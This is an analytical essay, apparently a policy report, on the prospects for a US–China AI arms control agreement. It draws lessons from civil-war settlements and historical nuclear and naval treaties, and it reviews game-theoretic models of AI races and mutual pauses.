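Observers can see whether troops have crossed a ceasefire line and count the weapons that rebels hand in. An AI agreement would have no ceasefire line, territory to transfer or army to disarm. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) repeats three contrasts between AI and nuclear weapons that Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison drew in 2023: private companies lead AI development, the technology is digital, and it can change substantially while diplomats are still negotiating.

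Because software is easy to copy, a state can't prove that it has given up a model by deleting it in front of inspectors. Even if inspectors have the model, they may not be able to tell what it would do. Fujimoto and Benz compare this with a problem under the treaty that banned intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, looked the same from outside, but only the SS-20 was banned. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No comparable measurement can show in advance whether an AI system will cause harm. Limits on compute are easier to verify because chips are physical objects, but the same chips can serve civilian or military purposes.

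Governments would also have to control companies whose interests differ from their own. Finke expects firms with money at stake to work hard to meet whatever condition would loosen the limits, whether or not the danger had fallen. Other groups might try to keep the limits after development had become safe. A government could be satisfied with an agreement while the companies that had to carry it out looked for ways around it.

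These problems make unmet interests a bigger obstacle, because a dissatisfied party has more opportunities to cheat. But being cheated would be less immediately dangerous than it is for rebels, who in Walter's account of civil wars lose their protection against the government when they disarm. The United States and China would keep their armies and nuclear weapons under an AI agreement, so either could survive being cheated for a while, unless the other's secret progress was fast enough to overcome those defences.

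Foreign troops can enforce a settlement between a government and rebels, but no third country could force the United States or China to comply with an AI agreement. Finke mentions proposals for members to hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so that any member could halt development by withholding its key. Finke thinks that without such a system, a great power's main reason to comply would be to avoid damaging its reputation.

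### When delay is a move

The United States and China negotiated for more than a year before their 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons, according to Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*. Finke puts the American lead in AI models at around seven months. If a treaty took as long to negotiate, the balance between the two countries could change before they signed it.

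Because of this speed, Finke proposes letting members leave an agreement at four months' notice. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement that obtains enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so the notice period is meant to let members stay ahead. Most of the 86 international agreements in a study that Finke cites require longer notice.

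Warring states suffer losses every day they delay a settlement, although patient ones may still hold out for better terms. States competing in AI can continue development while they talk. Prolonging the talks helps the country behind if the gap between them is closing, and the leader if it is widening. If each expects the gap to move in its own favour, both will wait. The United States and China may be in this position now. The option to wait makes unmet interests a greater obstacle to agreement, because a state can hope to satisfy them later without one.

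An approaching deal can also intensify competition. In Slantchev's model, the terms of peace depend on the military position when the parties settle, which explains why armies often fight for a last advantage just before an armistice. AI developers could similarly rush to finish large training runs before a cap took effect. Finke warns that they might also prepare for a burst of development if they expected an agreement to expire.

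Rapid changes of position can also help AI talks. Finke expects governments to revise their views on AI's risks and benefits faster than their views on most other policies. A government that rejects limits this year because it sees little danger might accept them after a serious accident, even if nobody has met its earlier demands.

### Which civil war findings apply to AI

Each additional party that must approve a deal can narrow the range of possible deals, even when there is no violence. A state able to wreck a limit on AI can have this effect, just as an extra rebel army can, depending on what it wants.

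Measurements from wars don't apply to AI talks. Han and Keskin's 29% figure for rival backers, for example, describes how quickly battle deaths fell below 25 a year. AI talks have no such end point, and there have been far too few of them to estimate a rate, so the figure can't be used to predict how long an AI treaty would take.

The other findings depend on conditions that AI talks meet only in part.

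| Civil war finding | Condition behind it | Does it apply to AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Backers with their own agendas hold out longer | They avoid most of the costs of war | Less so for loss of control, but still for states that profit from selling chips |
| Rival backers prolong wars | Each hides how much help it is giving | Probably, because states can transfer software more secretly than troops |
| Outside guarantees help settlements succeed | A third party can protect both sides | The fear of cheating applies, but the United States and China have no such protector |
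| Signatories can keep the peace without every armed group | The excluded groups can't ruin the deal for the rest | Only if the excluded states can't build dangerous AI themselves |

These judgements are inferences from the reasons researchers gave for their findings, and some of those reasons are themselves uncertain.

### Arms control, with old disputes attached

Arms control between rivals at peace may be a better comparison than peacemaking. The parties keep their armed forces, accept limits in return for limits on the other side, and have to check compliance without help from a stronger power. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests "a new START for AI", after the treaties in which the United States and Russia limited their long-range nuclear weapons. It notes that the main powers have decades of experience monitoring each other without trust.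 They could add remote monitoring and zero-knowledge proofs, which show cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

The history of arms control may also explain the lack of progress better than peacemaking does. Fujimoto and Benz write that the United States tried to lock in its nuclear advantage over the Soviet Union in the 1940s and 1950s. Most of that advantage was gone by the early 1960s, and the major treaties came only after a further build-up had made both sides less secure. If AI follows the same course, the United States will have little interest in limits while it expects to keep its lead. Fujimoto and Benz accept that it may be too early for AI arms control and instead suggest confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation rather than limits.

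One could reply that the United States and China will bring their existing disputes over other matters to AI talks. In August 2022, Beijing suspended a hotline with the United States after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. In November 2023, the two countries agreed to restore it, but they made little use of it afterwards, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. The dispute had nothing to do with how the hotline worked, so an AI incident channel could also be suspended or little used, even if its terms suited both governments.

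A state's ties to its allies can make agreement harder. Asialink attributes the slow progress on the nuclear statement partly to Russia, which had opposed similar language elsewhere, so Beijing would have exposed a difference with Moscow by agreeing with Washington. Slantchev describes a comparable problem in the Second World War, when the Western Allies feared that accepting anything less than Germany's unconditional surrender might split their alliance with the Soviet Union.

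Leaders also have limited time to discuss AI. At an hour-long meeting with Xi in Shenzhen, Trump raised Iran, the Strait of Hormuz and American farm exports, according to The Straits Times article *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. George Chen, a consultant quoted in the article, thought the two sides might start with easier subjects such as farm trade, to show results and build trust. That trust could eventually help AI talks, or the easier deals could give both leaders enough to announce without an AI agreement.

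The reply shows that an AI agreement can fail because of interests unrelated to AI, but it doesn't show that the parties have to settle their other disputes first. In May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union wanted the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty enough to sign it while American forces were bombing North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. Beijing gave up much less by suspending a hotline than either government would have by refusing to sign that treaty. An AI agreement may therefore be more likely to survive a crisis over Taiwan if both sides would lose something valuable by abandoning it.

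## What do arms control treaties show about unmet security demands?

Rivals seldom sign formal agreements to limit arms. Vaynman (2026), in *Enemies in Agreement*, counted about 225 since 1713, fewer than one a year, including terms that winners imposed on losers. For some of the best-known agreements and failed attempts, historians have good records of what governments demanded before anyone knew the outcome. With these records, researchers can check whether states signed without getting what they had demanded, and how long the agreements then lasted.

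### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. Its envoy Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities and inspect the rest. Under his plan, no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation, and the United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working.

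The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs before controls began, and it wanted to keep its veto. Baruch's terms would have required the Soviet Union to stop its bomb programme and open its territory first, trusting the United States to disarm afterwards. Moscow rejected the terms and tested its first bomb in August 1949.

Stalin might still have refused if the Americans had disarmed earlier, because he had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb and may have wanted one regardless.

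### Battleships in the Pacific

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain and Japan limited their total battleship tonnage in the ratio 5:5:3. Japan had demanded 70% of the American tonnage and got 60%. American codebreakers had read Tokyo's telegrams and knew Japan would accept 60% if it had to.

Japan did not get the 70% ratio it demanded, but the United States agreed not to fortify its bases in the Western Pacific, which, according to *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018), gave Japan a substantial advantage in Northeast Asia. To estimate that advantage roughly, suppose a fleet loses 10% of its strength for every 1,000 nautical miles it sails from its base. An American fleet with a strength of 10, sailing about 3,400 miles from Hawaii, would reach Japan with 6.6, only 10% more than Japan's 6. From a fortified base on Guam, about 1,350 miles away, it would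 arrive with 8.65, which is 24% more than the 7 Japan had wanted. On these assumptions, Japan was safer with the smaller fleet and the promise about bases than with the fleet it demanded and an American base on Guam, although Congress might never have paid for such a base.

The treaty had no inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is why it covered battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies and journalists could see them. The British Admiralty thought that counting ships did not require inspections.

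Aircraft and armies were harder to limit because factories could switch from civilian to military aircraft and governments could quickly call up trained conscripts. Inspections could have solved this. Allied inspectors had enforced limits on Germany after the First World War, and even the French, who wanted strict enforcement, admitted that the inspections had worked. But Britain did not want inspectors to see how far its stocks of war material had run down, since France might then doubt Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. American officials feared that Japan would learn too much from inspections about the defences of the Philippines. The powers signed no agreement on air or land forces.

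Japan demanded naval equality with Britain and the United States in 1934, was refused and gave notice that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty, which lapsed at the end of 1936. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to political change in Japan. Army officers had seized Manchuria in 1931, naval officers had assassinated the prime minister in 1932, and the navy had come under the control of opponents of the treaty's limit on Japan's capital ships (60% of British or American tonnage), some of whom had objected to it since 1922. The unmet demand contributed to the treaty's end, but only after the people who cared most about it had gained power.

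### Missiles and missile defences

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced two agreements in 1972. One froze the number of American and Soviet long-range missile launchers for five years. The other, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, restricted defences against such missiles. Coe and Vaynman compare SALT I with similar talks that failed in 1964. By 1972 each side could count the other's missile silos by satellite, so neither had to admit inspectors.

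Maurer's history of the ABM Treaty shows that American officials had conflicting demands. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird wanted a missile defence system with a dozen sites because he thought American technology would give the country a lasting advantage. Secretary of State William Rogers thought such defences would upset the nuclear balance and wanted to ban them. In August 1969 the Senate approved the first phase only because the vice president broke a tie. Laird concluded that Congress would not pay for the full system and accepted a strict limit, mainly to stop the Soviet Union from building more than the United States could.

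When Congress later seemed willing to fund more sites, the Defense Department tried to secure four American bases for every Soviet one. Moscow insisted on equal numbers, and each side was allowed two bases, later reduced to one. The department did win permission to keep a base for testing, continue research and leave the treaty if "supreme interests" required it. Soviet negotiators had thought the exit clause unnecessary. The United States used it in 2002 to build defences against countries such as North Korea and Iran, although Russia was complying with the treaty, as Perkovich notes in *No Losers*.

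The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union had wanted British and French missiles to count, and had refused to sign unless the United States limited its research on missile defence, but it dropped both demands.

These missiles were small and mobile, so satellites could not count them reliably. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". American officials later realised that they could not accept this themselves, because Soviet inspectors would learn about stealth technology and radar. In the second round they proposed access to a single production plant, with a sensor that could show whether a missile leaving it was banned without revealing the design of permitted missiles.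 Soviet leaders decided that their generals had resisted inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect real military secrets. Coe and Vaynman consider the change between the two rounds good evidence that fear of inspections had blocked a deal, since the weapons and the rivals were the same. But Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in between, and he wanted better relations for other reasons too.

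The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed almost 2,700 missiles by 1991 under the INF Treaty. The United States later accused Russia of deploying a banned missile, and left the treaty in August 2019. American officials also complained that China had never joined. In 2017 the commander of US forces in the Pacific told Congress that the treaty would have banned more than 90% of China's land-based missiles if China had been a member. Russia had similar worries about its neighbours. Perkovich calls secret violations illegitimate, but argues that cheating can be a sign that the military balance has moved against a party since it signed. He suggests that Russia may have believed this had happened to it under the INF Treaty. A cap on AI that bound only the United States and China could weaken in the same way if a third country caught up.

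### New START and the countries outside it

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each, on no more than 700 missiles and bombers. Russia had wanted limits on American missile defence, but got only an acknowledgement in the preamble that offensive and defensive weapons are related.

Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation, saying Russia could not allow American inspectors into its nuclear sites during the confrontation over Ukraine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Both governments said they still observed the treaty's limits, so the limits lasted about six years longer than the inspections.

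New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to observe its limits for another year if Washington did the same, but Trump ignored the offer and asked for a new treaty that included China. An American official called a treaty with only one nuclear power "simply inappropriate", as Fox News reported in *No limits, no inspections* (2026). Russia answered that a new treaty should then cover Britain and France too.

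China has more than 600 warheads, against more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia, and it wants them to make substantial cuts before it accepts any limit. According to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, the three countries' presidents discussed the matter in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and agreed only to hold dialogues on nuclear risks and on stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

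No simple formula would satisfy the United States, Russia and China. A freeze would keep China's arsenal permanently smaller than the other two. An equal cap of 1,550 deployed warheads would let China build well beyond the roughly 1,000 warheads that experts expect it to have by 2030, while the United States and Russia stayed at their current levels. The American demand may be partly tactical. Perkovich argues that recent administrations have made proposals they knew Beijing would reject, because appearing to seek arms control helped them win money from Congress for new weapons.

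### How much the fear of inspections explains

Coe and Vaynman find that interwar and Cold War agreements mostly covered weapons that rivals could count from outside. States accepted inspections only in rare cases, such as the INF Treaty, where they had found a way to prove compliance without revealing too much. The arms races they studied (between the wars, during the Cold War and in Iraq) make up almost 40% of all arming over the past two centuries, measured by inflation-adjusted military spending.

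This figure measures the size of the arms races, not how much fear of inspections contributed to them. Some talks would probably have failed even with perfect inspections because the parties disagreed about who should have more arms. Coe and Vaynman reply that rivals who can verify a deal should still prefer to reach the same military balance at lower cost. Maurer's account of Laird shows one limit to this reply. Laird expected American technology to improve the balance, so he did not want to keep the existing one at lower cost.

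### Unequal bargains

A much weaker state can offer less in negotiations and has more reason to fear the other side. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and sent inspectors to check. Iraq wanted an end to sanctions, but Saddam Hussein also wanted to survive, and the United States was helping opponents who sought to overthrow him.

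The two aims conflicted because inspectors had to search places that Saddam relied on for his safety. His palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, and he lived in them. The office responsible for concealing the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. American intelligence had penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used visits to contact coup plotters. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites linked to Saddam's security. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Iraq had already suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to restart them once sanctions ended.

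Coe and Vaynman conclude that if inspections had not endangered the regime, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse them, and it would have avoided war with the United States. That conclusion may be too strong, because American law had made removing Saddam official policy since 1998, so Washington might not have settled for proof of disarmament.

North Korea froze its plutonium programme under the Agreed Framework of October 1994. In return the United States promised two civilian power reactors, fuel oil and steps towards normal relations. International inspectors monitored the frozen sites, and the freeze held for eight years. But the reactors fell far behind schedule, relations never became normal, and North Korea secretly worked on uranium enrichment, another route to a bomb. In late 2002 the Bush administration, which had inherited the deal and distrusted it, confronted North Korea, and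 the fuel deliveries stopped. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, and in 2006 it tested a bomb. Analysts still dispute whether it cheated because the benefits came late or would have cheated anyway.

Ukraine inherited roughly 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads when the Soviet Union broke up, though Moscow controlled the launch codes. Ukraine asked for legally binding security guarantees. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain assured Ukraine that they would respect its borders, but they did not promise to defend it. Ukraine also received compensation, including fuel for its power stations. The last warheads left in 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022.

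Libya agreed in December 2003 to give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. Foreign experts removed much of the nuclear equipment within months, and the United States lifted most of its sanctions the following year. In 2011 NATO air strikes helped rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi, whom they then killed. Nobody had promised to protect him from an uprising, but North Korea's government described Libya's disarmament as a trick to make the country easier to attack.

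Ukraine and Libya gave up weapons or equipment that they couldn't quickly replace, while the other governments could later change how they treated the two countries. This is an especially severe form of the commitment problem. Signing may still have been the best choice at the time. Ukraine would have faced isolation and a hostile Russia if it had kept warheads it could not easily use.

### The Iran deal and its aftermath

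Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran limited its uranium enrichment and admitted inspectors in exchange for sanctions relief. It had publicly demanded that all sanctions be lifted immediately, but accepted a deal that lifted some of them in phases. Coe and Vaynman point out that the deal let inspectors closely monitor reactors and enrichment plants but not military bases, where they could have gathered information useful for an attack. Critics considered this a loophole. Coe and Vaynman think Iran might have rejected a deal that closed it.

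In 2018 Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal to try to force better terms, although Iran was complying. Iran then exceeded the deal's nuclear limits. In June 2025 Israel and the United States ended talks on a new deal when they bombed Iran's nuclear sites, which inspectors had visited almost daily for years, as The National reported in *IAEA vote urges Iran to come clean about nuclear programme* (2025). The UN Security Council's earlier sanctions on Iran came back into force that September, and a wider war began in February 2026.

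In June 2026, the United States and Iran signed an outline for ending the war (Reuters, *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections*, 2026), but they soon disagreed about what it meant. The head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, said his inspectors would visit the enrichment sites, while Tehran said they could do so only after a final deal (AP, *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites*, 2026). By November, inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites, and nobody outside Iran could account for its highly enriched uranium (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

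Iran now demands a permanent end to the war before it readmits inspectors. A deputy foreign minister said the agency probably wanted to learn how well American weapons had worked, according to Arab News' *Iran rules out UN inspections of damaged nuclear sites until war ends*. This fear is plausible because a damage report could help an enemy plan the next strike. Iran may also be hiding the uranium. Western governments insist in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026) that no technical or safety reason prevents inspections, but this doesn't address Iran's objection about military secrets.

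### Unmet interests and changed interests

The table compares the ten cases. Its last column simplifies, because most of these deals ended for more than one reason.

| Deal | Demand or interest left unmet | How others checked compliance | How long it held | Main reason it failed or ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Soviet Union: American disarmament first | Proposed international ownership and inspection | Never agreed | Moscow found the terms unacceptable |
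| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Japan: 70% of American tonnage | Spies and press reports | Almost 15 years | New leaders in Japan |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | US Defense Department: more bases than Moscow | Satellites | 30 years | New American priorities |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Soviet Union: limits on British and French missiles | Inspections, satellites and sensors | 31 years | Russian cheating and China's build-up |
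| New START, 2010 | Russia: limits on missile defence | Inspections until 2020, and satellites | 15 years | Expired, with no agreement on who should join a successor |
| Iraq's disarmament, 1991 | Iraq: safety of the regime | Inspections that Iraq obstructed | Never settled | Adequate inspections endangered the regime |
| North Korea, 1994 | North Korea: normal relations | Inspectors at frozen sites | 8 years | Cheating, late benefits and a new American government |
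| Ukraine, 1994 | Ukraine: binding guarantees | Removal of the warheads | Until 2014 | Russian attack |
| Libya, 2003 | Libya: lasting safety for the regime | Removal of equipment | Until 2011 | Overthrow of the regime |
| Iran, 2015 | Iran: immediate end to all sanctions | Inspectors at declared sites | 3 years | New American government |

The Baruch Plan and Iraq's disarmament are the clearest cases of efforts that failed because they left an essential interest unmet. Each would have required a government to accept a danger it considered worse than having no deal. Both cases support the participation claim.

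The history of arms control counts against the claim that states sign agreements only when their security demands are met. Japan in 1922, the Soviet Union in 1987, Ukraine in 1994, Russia in 2010 and Iran in 2015 all signed without getting something they had asked for. Some of these agreements lasted for decades.

Most of the agreements that took effect ended because governments or circumstances changed. The ABM Treaty served American interests well enough for years, until a later government wanted defences that the treaty prohibited. The Iran deal ended because a new president valued it less than his predecessor had, though its terms had not changed. Better terms in 2015 might have made withdrawal less attractive, but negotiators would have had to satisfy a politician who was not yet in office.

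New START is harder to classify. It expired at the end of its term, but the lack of a successor reflects the current interests of governments that disagree about who should join one. The North Korean case is harder still, because both sides fell short of their promises and each blamed the other.

### Whether the treaties restrained anyone

States may keep to a treaty only because it requires little of them. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) proposed judging a treaty by its depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. If a country would build 100 missiles without a treaty, and a treaty allows 100, the country can comply fully without changing its plans. If the treaty allows 50 and the country builds 60, it has cheated, but it has still built 40 fewer missiles than it otherwise would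 have. Deep treaties give states more reason to cheat, so they need stronger enforcement.

If the treaties were shallow, they cannot show that states accept serious limits while their security demands are unmet. Some evidence suggests that they were. The United States offered to limit missile defences to roughly what Congress would fund. SALT I froze launchers but let both sides put more warheads on each missile, which they did. Perkovich adds that American presidents have often won support for treaties by promising money for weapons the treaties did not cover.

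Dodge (2026) makes a harsher criticism in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, arguing that the United States obeys agreements while its adversaries ignore inconvenient ones. Russia's violation of the INF Treaty supports this. The Soviet warhead build-up after 1972, which Dodge also cites, is weaker evidence because SALT I did not limit warheads. Perkovich accepts that Russia has tended to cheat but observes that the United States has tended to withdraw, which can leave the other side just as exposed.

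Other treaties did restrain their members. The INF Treaty removed missiles that the United States and the Soviet Union had already paid for and deployed, and it had the most intrusive inspections of the superpower agreements of its time, which fits the argument about depth. Coe and Vaynman find that the naval treaties reduced spending on large warships for more than a decade, even though the powers kept building other weapons. The navies also scrapped ships and cancelled others under construction. But some of the cancelled ships might never have been finished anyway, because in 1921 Congress was reluctant to finance a naval race and Japan could barely afford one.

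The choice of cases can also mislead. States that refuse to sign without a particular concession leave no treaty behind, so a list of signed treaties makes unmet demands look less important than they are. A list of famous collapses would make them look more important than they are. Coe and Vaynman partly avoid the problem by pairing failed talks with later successes over the same weapons, as with the two rounds of INF talks, but they still chose their cases knowing how each had ended. A better test would start with all rival states that could gain from an arms limit, including those that never negotiated. The ten cases above are not such a sample, so they can show that states sometimes sign without getting what they demanded, but not how often.

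### When domestic politics opens a chance

Vaynman argues that political instability can make arms control agreements possible, because it makes a rival less sure of its old beliefs about the other side. Instability might still be bad for arms control if most treaties end because governments change.

A state that is confident its enemy will cheat has no reason to negotiate. Suppose a deal with inspections is worth 10 to the state if the enemy complies and −5 if the enemy tries to cheat, and no deal is worth 0. If the state thinks the chance of cheating is 90%, the deal is worth 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 5 = −3.5. If turmoil in the enemy's government lowers that estimate to 50%, the deal is worth 2.5. Without inspections, cheating might be worth −20 to the state instead of −5, and the deal would be worth −5 even at the lower estimate. Vaynman therefore expects enemies to sign strictly monitored agreements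 when turmoil makes cheating seem less certain. States that used to trust each other respond to new doubts by replacing informal understandings with formal agreements and light checks.

The INF Treaty fits this account. In 1987 Reagan's advisers argued about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. Gorbachev's advisers had been studying Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran–Contra scandal and his party's defeat in the 1986 midterm elections. Vaynman thinks these doubts probably helped the two governments reach a deal.

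Political change can have this effect without satisfying anyone's demands, as long as it makes a rival less certain of bad faith. By this reasoning, the Democrats' victory in the November 2026 midterms would improve the chances of an AI agreement if it made Beijing less sure that Washington wanted to keep China behind. It may instead make Beijing more sure, since the Democrats are expected to favour strict chip controls.

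## Could restraint on AI serve a state's own interest without concessions?

Negotiators usually have to offer a rival something in return for restraint, but with dangerous AI this might be unnecessary. A loss of control over AI could harm every state, so a government might hold back for its own sake. Researchers have recently tested this argument with game theory. In several models, enough danger makes a mutual pause stable, but in one, states race even though they expect racing to leave them worse off.

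### How danger changes the incentive to race

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the usual reasons for racing to build superintelligence are also reasons not to. Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds human performance at virtually all economically relevant tasks. If it would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race to build it raises the risk of war between great powers, of losing control of the AI and of undermining liberal democracy. A state that puts its survival first should therefore prefer to cooperate. They call this a trust dilemma, in which each state races only because it fears that the other will.

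In a trust dilemma, unlike a prisoner's dilemma, a state does worse by racing alone than it would if neither state raced. In the earlier invented example, Brel expected 60 if both states stopped and 80 if it raced while Arden stopped, so it wanted to race either way. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives each state 5 if neither races but only 3 to a state that races alone, on the grounds that racing is dangerous even for the winner. Brel would also prefer both states stopping to racing alone if racing alone carried more than a 40% chance of catastrophe, instead of the 20% in the example.

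In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) calculated how dangerous the race must be before it stops being a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the first state to build AGI gains 100 and the other gains 20. Two states that make the same choice have equal chances of being first, but a state that hurries while its rival takes care has a 70% chance. Hurrying alone therefore raises a state's expected gain by 0.2 × 80 = 16, but it also creates risks for both states. If the expected harm to each is below 16, each state hurries whatever the other does. If it is above 16, mutual care is stable, meaning that neither state would gain by hurrying alone, and neither needs a concession from the other to keep taking care.

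However, it is also stable for both states to hurry, no matter how great the danger. Once one state hurries, both face the same danger whether or not the other hurries too. By hurrying, the second state raises its chance of being first from 30% to 50%, which is again worth 16. In this model, danger can make a joint slowdown possible, but it can't end a race that both sides expect.

Even when the danger is too small to prevent a race, states may still be careful if care earns them more than hurrying before AGI arrives, perhaps because customers pay more for reliable products. In another version of the model, the race lasts many rounds and AGI may arrive in any of them. Suppose the shared cost is only 10, which is too low to prevent a race by itself. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, mutual care is still stable as long as a state earns at least 0.67 more per round by being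 careful than by hurrying. If the chance is 50%, it has to earn at least 6 more per round. Restraint therefore becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer.

### Four possible outcomes

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, modelled a moratorium on superintelligence between two states. Their results depend on four quantities:

- The capability gap is how far one state leads the other. It determines each state's chance of winning if both make the same choice.
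- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of lost control, C, is how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the value of winning safely, which counts as 1.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, reflects doubt about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. The higher it is, the less a lead or extra speed improves a state's chance of winning.

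In this model, a state that pauses takes no risk, but if a state races and wins, its system has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues base this figure on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of disasters such as a permanent loss of human control. The 15% is a judgement, since it doesn't follow directly from the surveys.

The formulas in the paper's appendix show how the outcome depends on C. This example assumes two equally capable states, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. If one races while the other pauses, the racing state's chance of winning rises from 50% to about 82%. Its expected value is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), compared with 0.5 if both pause. The table gives a state's expected value for three levels of C.

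| What the state and its rival do | C = 1 | C = 3 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The state races, the rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.53 |
| The state pauses, the rival races | 0.06 | −0.19 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.03 | −1.08 |

C is how bad a state thinks losing control would be, relative to how good winning would be. For two equal states, when C is below about 1.59, racing is better whatever the rival does, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call preemption. When C is between about 1.59 and 8.86, each state does best by copying its rival, so a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable. They call this outcome trust. When C is above about 8.86, pausing is better whatever the rival does, which they call safe harmony. Two equal states could therefore sustain a pause once C is above the lower threshold, but they would be sure to pause only above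 the higher one.

The remaining outcome, subversion, requires a capability gap. The leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and would probably win anyway, while the laggard races because racing gives it its only real chance of winning. If the leader would win 90% of the time when both make the same choice, subversion occurs when C is between about 0.97 and 3.66.

States can also move from one outcome to another without becoming more afraid. If W falls to 0.7, so that the loser of a safe race keeps 30% of the value, the two thresholds for equal states drop from 1.59 and 8.86 to 0.81 and 5.9. A credible promise to share the benefits of AI is a concession that would have this effect, so in this model concessions and fear can substitute for each other. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the thresholds even further, to 0.76 and 2.16, because racing then gives less of an advantage.

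The result also depends on the assumed 15% risk from racing. At 5%, a mutual pause between equal states would become stable only when C reached 2.93.

The model also makes assumptions that favor the moratorium. It assumes that two states that pause still have an even chance each of winning the full value of superintelligence, as if they could build it later without risk and lose nothing by waiting. A government that expected to lose years of economic growth would value the pause at less than 0.5. When C is 3, it would still prefer a mutual pause to racing alone as long as the delay reduced the pause's value by no more than about a third. When C is only slightly above 1.59, almost any loss from delay would restart the race.

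### Why more danger may not stop a race

Tan (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. In Tan's model, two states are close to deploying AGI, and each expects the other to deploy first if it waits. Suppose safe AGI is worth 100 to the state that deploys first and nothing to the other. Deployment costs 10, and there is a 50% chance that the AGI is unsafe, in which case each state would lose 200. The state that deploys expects 50 − 100 − 10 = −60. The state that waits expects −100, because it bears the same risk with no chance of the benefit. Each state would therefore rather deploy first, even though it expects a loss.

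Tan calls the conditions under which this happens the "suicide region", the term that the Lowy Institute article applied to Washington and Beijing. With these numbers, the region covers any AGI worth between 20 and 220. If the harm from a catastrophe were 400 instead of 200, the region would stretch from 20 to 420. The lower limit stays at 20 because a catastrophe would do the same harm to the state that deploys and the state that waits, so the harm cancels out when a state compares deploying with waiting.

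The models differ mainly on whether a state can reduce the danger by holding back alone. It can't in Tan's model, or in the model by Abraham and colleagues once the other state hurries. But in the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state that pauses while an equal rival races lowers the chance of catastrophe from 15% to about 12%, because it may still win, and do so safely. If the catastrophe is bad enough, that reduction outweighs the better chance of winning that the state would get by racing.

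Holding back alone can also help in the model from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). The model has two companies, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results might apply to the United States and China. The danger begins when the more capable company gets ahead of safety research, which advances at a fixed speed. The leading company can remove the danger for a while by slowing down, because its rival's weaker system is still safe.

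Suppose a year of full-speed progress raises a company's profits by 10%, a year of its rival's progress lowers them by 5%, and safety research moves at half of full speed. If the risk from getting ahead of safety research is constant and below about 2.5% a year, the companies can't sustain a slowdown. If it is between 2.5% and 5%, both racing and keeping pace with safety research are stable. Above 5%, keeping pace is stable and racing all the time is not.

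It is unclear which of these assumptions fits the United States and China. If the main danger is an accident with the most advanced system, a leader that slows down makes the world safer until its rival catches up. If the danger comes from any state that builds AGI, and the rival will soon build it anyway, Tan's assumption is closer to the truth.

Both states in Tan's model could still gain from an agreement. The model leaves out the possibility that both wait, because each state can only deploy or let the other deploy. If they could bind themselves not to deploy, each would get 0 instead of −60 or −100, a combined gain of 160. They race because they have a commitment problem, in which neither can rely on the other to wait.

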